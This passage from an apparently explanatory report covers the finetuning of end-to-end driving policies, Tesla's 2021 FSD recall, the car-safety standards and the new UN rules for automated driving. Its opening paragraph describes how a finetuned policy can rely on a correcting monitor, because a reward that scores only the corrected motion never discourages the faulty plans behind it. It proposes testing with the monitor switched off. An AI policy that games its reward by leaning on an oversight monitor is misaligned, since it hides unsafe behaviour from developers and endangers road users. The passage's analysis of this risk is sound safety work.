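If a monitor corrects the policy's motion during finetuning and the reward depends only on the corrected motion, the reward does not discourage plans that the monitor repairs. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect, in which a controller can keep a zigzagging plan from affecting the score. Developers should test the finetuned policy with the monitor on and, in simulation, with it off.

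### A recall after a software update

Tesla's October 2021 recall shows how an update can change a car's behaviour in ways that depend on more than the driving scene. Within hours of Tesla sending a new version of its "Full Self-Driving" beta to selected customers, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. Tesla withdrew the version, released a corrected one within days and recalled 11,704 vehicles. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

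In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, Tesla traced the fault to a loss of communication between two chips in the driving computer, which could happen when the car woke from standby. The networks processing the video then ran less consistently and sometimes incorrectly estimated the speed of other vehicles, which triggered the brakes.

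The recall report doesn't list the tests Tesla had run beforehand, so we can only infer the gap in them from the fault. To reproduce the fault, a test would have to put the car into standby, wake it and then drive it near other vehicles. Replaying scenes on a computer that is already running wouldn't reproduce it, however many scenes the test contained. Preference finetuning played no known part in this fault, but a finetuned policy also reaches customers as new software on an existing computer.

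As intended, releasing to a small group first limited the fault to thousands of cars instead of Tesla's whole fleet, but customers on public roads were still the first to find it.

### What the standards ask of a retrained network

Older car-safety standards fit end-to-end policies poorly. ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose failures engineers can list. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the best-performing end-to-end policies are the hardest to break down into such components. Three newer standards address this problem at different levels.

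ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a finetuned policy might cut a corner because its reward favoured progress, even though the network and computer are working as designed. Under the standard, developers test the hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. Finetuning may make a situation hazardous that was harmless with the parent policy, so developers need to repeat both tasks for whatever the change could affect.

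ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to develop them. Its general data requirements would cover preference data. A developer would need to show which scenes the ratings cover, what instructions raters received and what errors the labels contain. If a model supplied the preferences, those errors include the model's mistakes.

UL 4600 covers the whole product and its safety case. When a component changes, the developer has to identify and update the claims and evidence the change affects. New network parameters affect nearly every row of the example case, though the company can probably reuse evidence about unchanged parts such as the brakes. These standards organise the argument but don't set an acceptable crash rate or a minimum preference score.

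### The law in October 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release.

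Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that developers must also submit a safety case under the draft regulation. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as relying on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. A developer could include a preference score in the evidence but would have to explain why the score is credible.

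The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. The version under the 1958 agreement lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists this version as number 185. The version under the 1998 agreement does not include this mutual recognition, and the United States, Canada and China voted for it, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

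Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gave a date about a month after adoption, while the secretary of the responsible UN working group told AFP he expected January 2027. The January date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives member countries six months to object. On that timetable, Regulation 185 isn't yet in force.

| Jurisdiction | Permission for an automated driving system | A retrained policy |
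|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval by a national authority | Assessed as a software update; may need the approval extended |
| EU | Type approval, with documents showing freedom from unreasonable risk | Same approach |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Depends on detailed regulations under the Act |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; some states require permits | No general federal approval before release |
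| China | Government approval | Approval needed to add or update automated driving functions |

For countries that use UN approvals, a UN document on AI in vehicles treats a retrained system as a new version, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Developers must validate, verify and assess it again, then deliver it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. This doesn't always require a new approval, because under that regulation the manufacturer determines whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and goes back to the authority if it does. Finetuning can change how the car drives in any scene, so it would be hard to argue that it never affects what was approved.

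The EU already has approval rules for automated driving systems that combine performance tests with manufacturers' evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The British government plans to bring its full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The American vote for the global rules didn't change US law, because each country has to put the 1998 version into effect through its own rulemaking. So in practice, a US developer can usually decide for itself whether a finetuned policy is ready, subject to any state permit. NHTSA can still investigate a defect and seek a recall after release.

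Since 2021, China has required carmakers to get approval before adding or updating automated driving functions over the air. It is also drafting mandatory standards for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. At both levels the system does all the driving under set conditions, and at Level 4 it needs no human as a fallback. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will build on the global rules and add more detailed technical requirements.

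The new UN rules exclude assisted driving, in which a person remains responsible, so they don't cover many of the learned policies in cars on sale today. A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers assisted driving and has sections on validating the system, identifying its software and extending an approval after a modification.

Published descriptions of these rules don't mention preference data. *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (University of Warwick, 2026) quotes a Warwick expert who calls the UN regulation technology-neutral. Such rules apply to the vehicle's behaviour however its developer trained it, which avoids tying the law to methods that may soon be obsolete. However, an assessor may never ask who rated the trajectories, or whether a model did, unless the developer includes the ratings in the safety case.

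More specific guidance may follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft guide to the new rules covers safety cases and the credibility of simulations, and its drafters planned to submit it to the UN working group in September 2026. End-to-end systems are also on the agenda of a follow-up group, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.
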